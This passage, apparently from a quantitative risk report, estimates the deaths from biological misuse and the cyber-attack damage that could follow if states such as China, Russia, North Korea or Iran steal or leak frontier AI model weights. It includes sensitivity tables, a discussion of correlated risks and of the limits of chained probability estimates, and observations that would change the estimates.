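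Later models could be more dangerous. If the stolen model could also identify new viruses, Righetti's estimate of added deaths would rise to about 48,000 a year, and our estimate of 60 deaths would rise to 240. A lag that never closed would matter as much, because each further year without a free equivalent adds 120 deaths with the original model. Two years of advantage would lead to 240 deaths with that model, or 960 with the more capable one.

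### Damage from cyber attacks

For cyber attacks, we have usable numbers for both the state's own use and a leak. The table again uses six months of advantage, with an assumed $10 billion of damage per destructive attack. The added chances come from the working ranges in the section on cyber attacks. For a leak, the table uses 6 percentage points, from a range of 3 to 12.

| Who uses the model | Chance that they get it | Added yearly chance of a destructive attack | Expected damage |
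|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.8% | 0.1 points | $0.3 million |
| Russia | 2.0% | 0.1 points | $0.1 million |
| North Korea | 1.0% | 3 points | $1.5 million |
| Iran | 1.0% | 3 points | $1.5 million |
| Others, after a leak | 1.0% | 6 points | $3.0 million |
| Total | | | $6.4 million |

For North Korea, the arithmetic is 0.01 × 0.03 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $1.5 million. North Korea and Iran account for a fifth of the expected thefts but nearly nine-tenths of the damage from states' own use, because China and Russia can already build such weapons. A single estimate of the chance that "a state" steals a model would not show this difference.

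The thefts in the table would add only 0.06 percentage points to the existing annual risk of a worm that costs at least $1 billion. Halstead and Righetti put that risk at about 13%, having counted two such worms between 2009 and 2025.

Halstead and Righetti's overall estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion a year gives a higher figure for the leak, between $5 million and $50 million. Their model allows for damage of up to $150 billion per attack, so a few disasters raise the average.

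The table also leaves out espionage, ordinary crime and war. If a stolen model added between $40 million and $400 million a year in expected wartime damage, as in the earlier example, thefts by China and Russia would add between $1.6 million and $16 million. War alone could therefore matter more than everything in the table.

A very large attack on a power grid is harder to include in the estimate. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that causing $100 billion in damage would require about 100 million people to lose power for about a week. That is 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The report finds no single technical obstacle that AI could remove, so a stolen model would probably change this risk less than the risk from worms.

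### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time, while keeping the others at their central values, shows where better evidence would help most.

| Input | Low, central, high | Expected deaths (low to high) | Expected cyber damage (low to high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft | 1.5%, 10%, 39% | 9 to 234 | $0.8 million to $28 million |
| Chance of a leak after a theft | 5%, 10%, 30% | 30 to 180 | $5 million to $12 million |
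| Months of advantage | 1, 6, 24 | 10 to 240 | $1 million to $26 million |
| Added deaths a year after a leak | 1,300, 12,000, 100,000 | 7 to 500 | Not used |
| Damage per destructive attack | $1 billion, $10 billion, $150 billion | Not used | $0.6 million to $96 million |
| Added yearly chance of an attack by North Korea or Iran | 0.1, 3, 38 points | Not used | $3.5 million to $41 million |

Expected deaths vary most with the assumed harm after a leak. The low value for that harm corresponds to an added epidemic risk of 0.1 percentage points a year, and the high value, 100,000, is the informal estimate for open release. A laboratory trial with current models could therefore improve the estimate more than new information about Chinese spies. But this ranking depends on the ranges used. If we replace the 100,000 with the 48,000 for a model that can identify new viruses, the top of the range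 falls to 240 deaths, about the same as for theft or the length of the advantage.

Damage per attack affects the cyber estimate most, followed by North Korea's and Iran's willingness to attack. The high value for willingness uses the experts' median of 57%. Those experts were judging whether at least one such state would attack, so applying their answer to each state separately overstates the risk.

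The central result is also lower than the average over all the possibilities, because each input could be much higher than its central value but only a little lower in absolute terms. For quantities with no natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with

mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

Applying this to all four inputs for deaths gives 13.4% for theft, 12.5% for a leak, 8.2 months of advantage and about 24,900 deaths a year. Their product is about 280 expected deaths, nearly five times the central figure. A decision that depends on expected deaths should use the 280, although that figure is even more sensitive to the guesses at the top of each range.

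### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the steps are independent. An international crisis breaks this assumption, because it gives states more reason to steal a model and also more reason to use it destructively. Suppose that one year in ten brings a crisis, with these invented chances:

| Kind of year | Share of years | Chance of theft | Chance of destructive use after a theft | Both |
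|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Crisis | 10% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Average | | 9.5% | 2.9% | 1.05% |

The chance of a theft followed by destructive use is 1.05%, almost four times the 0.28% obtained by multiplying the two averages. Multiplying them gives too low a figure because it uses the chance of destructive use in an average year, while most of the danger comes from thefts in crisis years. The chance of destructive use after a typical theft is 11% (1.05 ÷ 9.5). Anyone estimating the chance of misuse "given a theft" should therefore imagine the sort of year in which a theft is likely.

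The developers share weaknesses, so their risks are not independent. Suppose each of the five has a 2% chance of losing a model in a given year. If the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one would be 9.6% and the chance of two or more would be 0.4%. If the whole risk instead came from one flaw in software they all use, and a thief who found it stole from all five, both chances would be 2%. The expected number of thefts is the same in either case. Shared suppliers therefore make a year with no thefts more likely, but they also make a year with several thefts about five times as likely in this example.

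One theft can also lead to another. A state could use the stolen model to look for flaws at other companies, or a rival state could hurry to catch up. If the yearly rate of theft starts at 0.10 and rises to 0.30 after the first theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year stays at 9.5%, but the chance of two or more increases from 0.5% to 1.3%. The first theft could instead lower the rate if it frightened the remaining developers into improving their security.

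Murray and colleagues can represent a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, as a separate factor that affects several steps. They also run their simulations with one expert's answers at a time, so a pessimist's high numbers stay together. But their method leaves out some connections, such as the tendency for more attackers to try when success becomes more likely, which would matter for theft too.

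### The objection that the precision is false

A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that experts' direct estimates of the damage would be much more informative than a calculation that multiplies separate factors. The factors can change, since attackers may rush in when an attack becomes profitable and defenders may improve their security after losing too much money. Estimates of model theft have the same problem, because a developer that discovers a serious attempt will probably change its defences before the next one.

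Long chains can also bias an estimate downward. Suppose a theft requires five steps, each with a true chance of 70% once the earlier ones have succeeded. The true chance of theft is 17%, but an analyst who cautiously gives each step 50% gets 3%. This mistake is easy to make because a spy service that has got through three steps has shown skill, so its chances at the fourth should be better than average. Chains also miss routes that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this, but set the allowance for such routes to zero to keep their model simple.

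They themselves advise against splitting a step further when that would add more error than estimating it directly. Halstead and Righetti similarly note that simple models often forecast as well as complicated ones, especially when data are scarce, and that every extra input gives the researcher another choice that readers can't easily check. This is a good reason to estimate each state's rate of theft directly, as in the table above, instead of multiplying chances for RAND's 38 routes.

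An explicit chain is useful because it shows where people disagree. Two people who put the chance of a theft at 2% and 30% can't learn much from comparing those numbers. If they write down their inputs, they may find that they agree about security but disagree about how often China tries. The companies' answers to Khanna could help settle that disagreement. Murray and colleagues publish specific numbers in their cyber study for this reason.

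A direct estimate is still a useful check. Halstead and Righetti used both methods for worms, and their respondents' direct answers also suggested that AI would raise the risk several times over. For theft, the chain's central estimate of 9.5% is fairly close to the vote's minimum of 13%, although both rely on some of the same evidence and assumptions.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs. They sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one expert in a field with plenty of recorded attacks. A reviewer would have far less evidence for judging an invented figure about a secret weapons programme.

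The final result is even harder to check. It should eventually be possible to check a forecast that AI will multiply cyber damage by ten against global losses, but GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that existing estimates of those losses vary widely. An added $6 million a year would be too small to detect in any of them. The results here are therefore best read as orders of magnitude, and even those could be wrong if a missing term, such as a state's biological programme, turned out to be large.

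### What should change the estimate

A known theft should change the estimate much more than another year without one. Suppose an analyst weights the low, central and high rates at 25%, 50% and 25%, which gives an average yearly chance of theft of 15%. If half of thefts become known within the year, the average falls only to 13.7% after a year with no known theft, but rises to 30% after a year with one, because the high rate then looks much more plausible.

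Other observations bear on particular inputs:

| Observation | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Developers disclose many serious attempts on their weights | Raises the attempt rate, but lowers the success rate if all of them failed |
| A hired team copies out a dummy weight file unnoticed | Raises the success rate and lowers the share of thefts assumed to become known |
| A state gives a stolen model to several companies | Raises the chance of a leak from about 4% to 30% |
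| Chinese developers stop releasing their best models | Lengthens the advantage from a theft and gives other states more reason to steal |
| A free model matches the best closed ones | Shortens the advantage, possibly to nothing |
| A laboratory trial finds that current models help beginners very little | Lowers the added deaths after a leak |
| A law requires DNA companies to check every order | Lowers the added deaths after a leak |
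| Tension between major powers rises sharply | Raises theft and destructive use together |

AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* cites reports from August 2026 that Iranian hackers broke into a British power plant in July and shut it down for four days. If the attribution is right, Iran is more willing to disrupt foreign infrastructure than the 4% willingness assumed in the central case might suggest. But a short shutdown at one plant is much smaller than a $1 billion attack, and nothing indicates that the hackers had a stolen model. The incident therefore also raises the baseline, which is the harm Iran can do without stealing a model.
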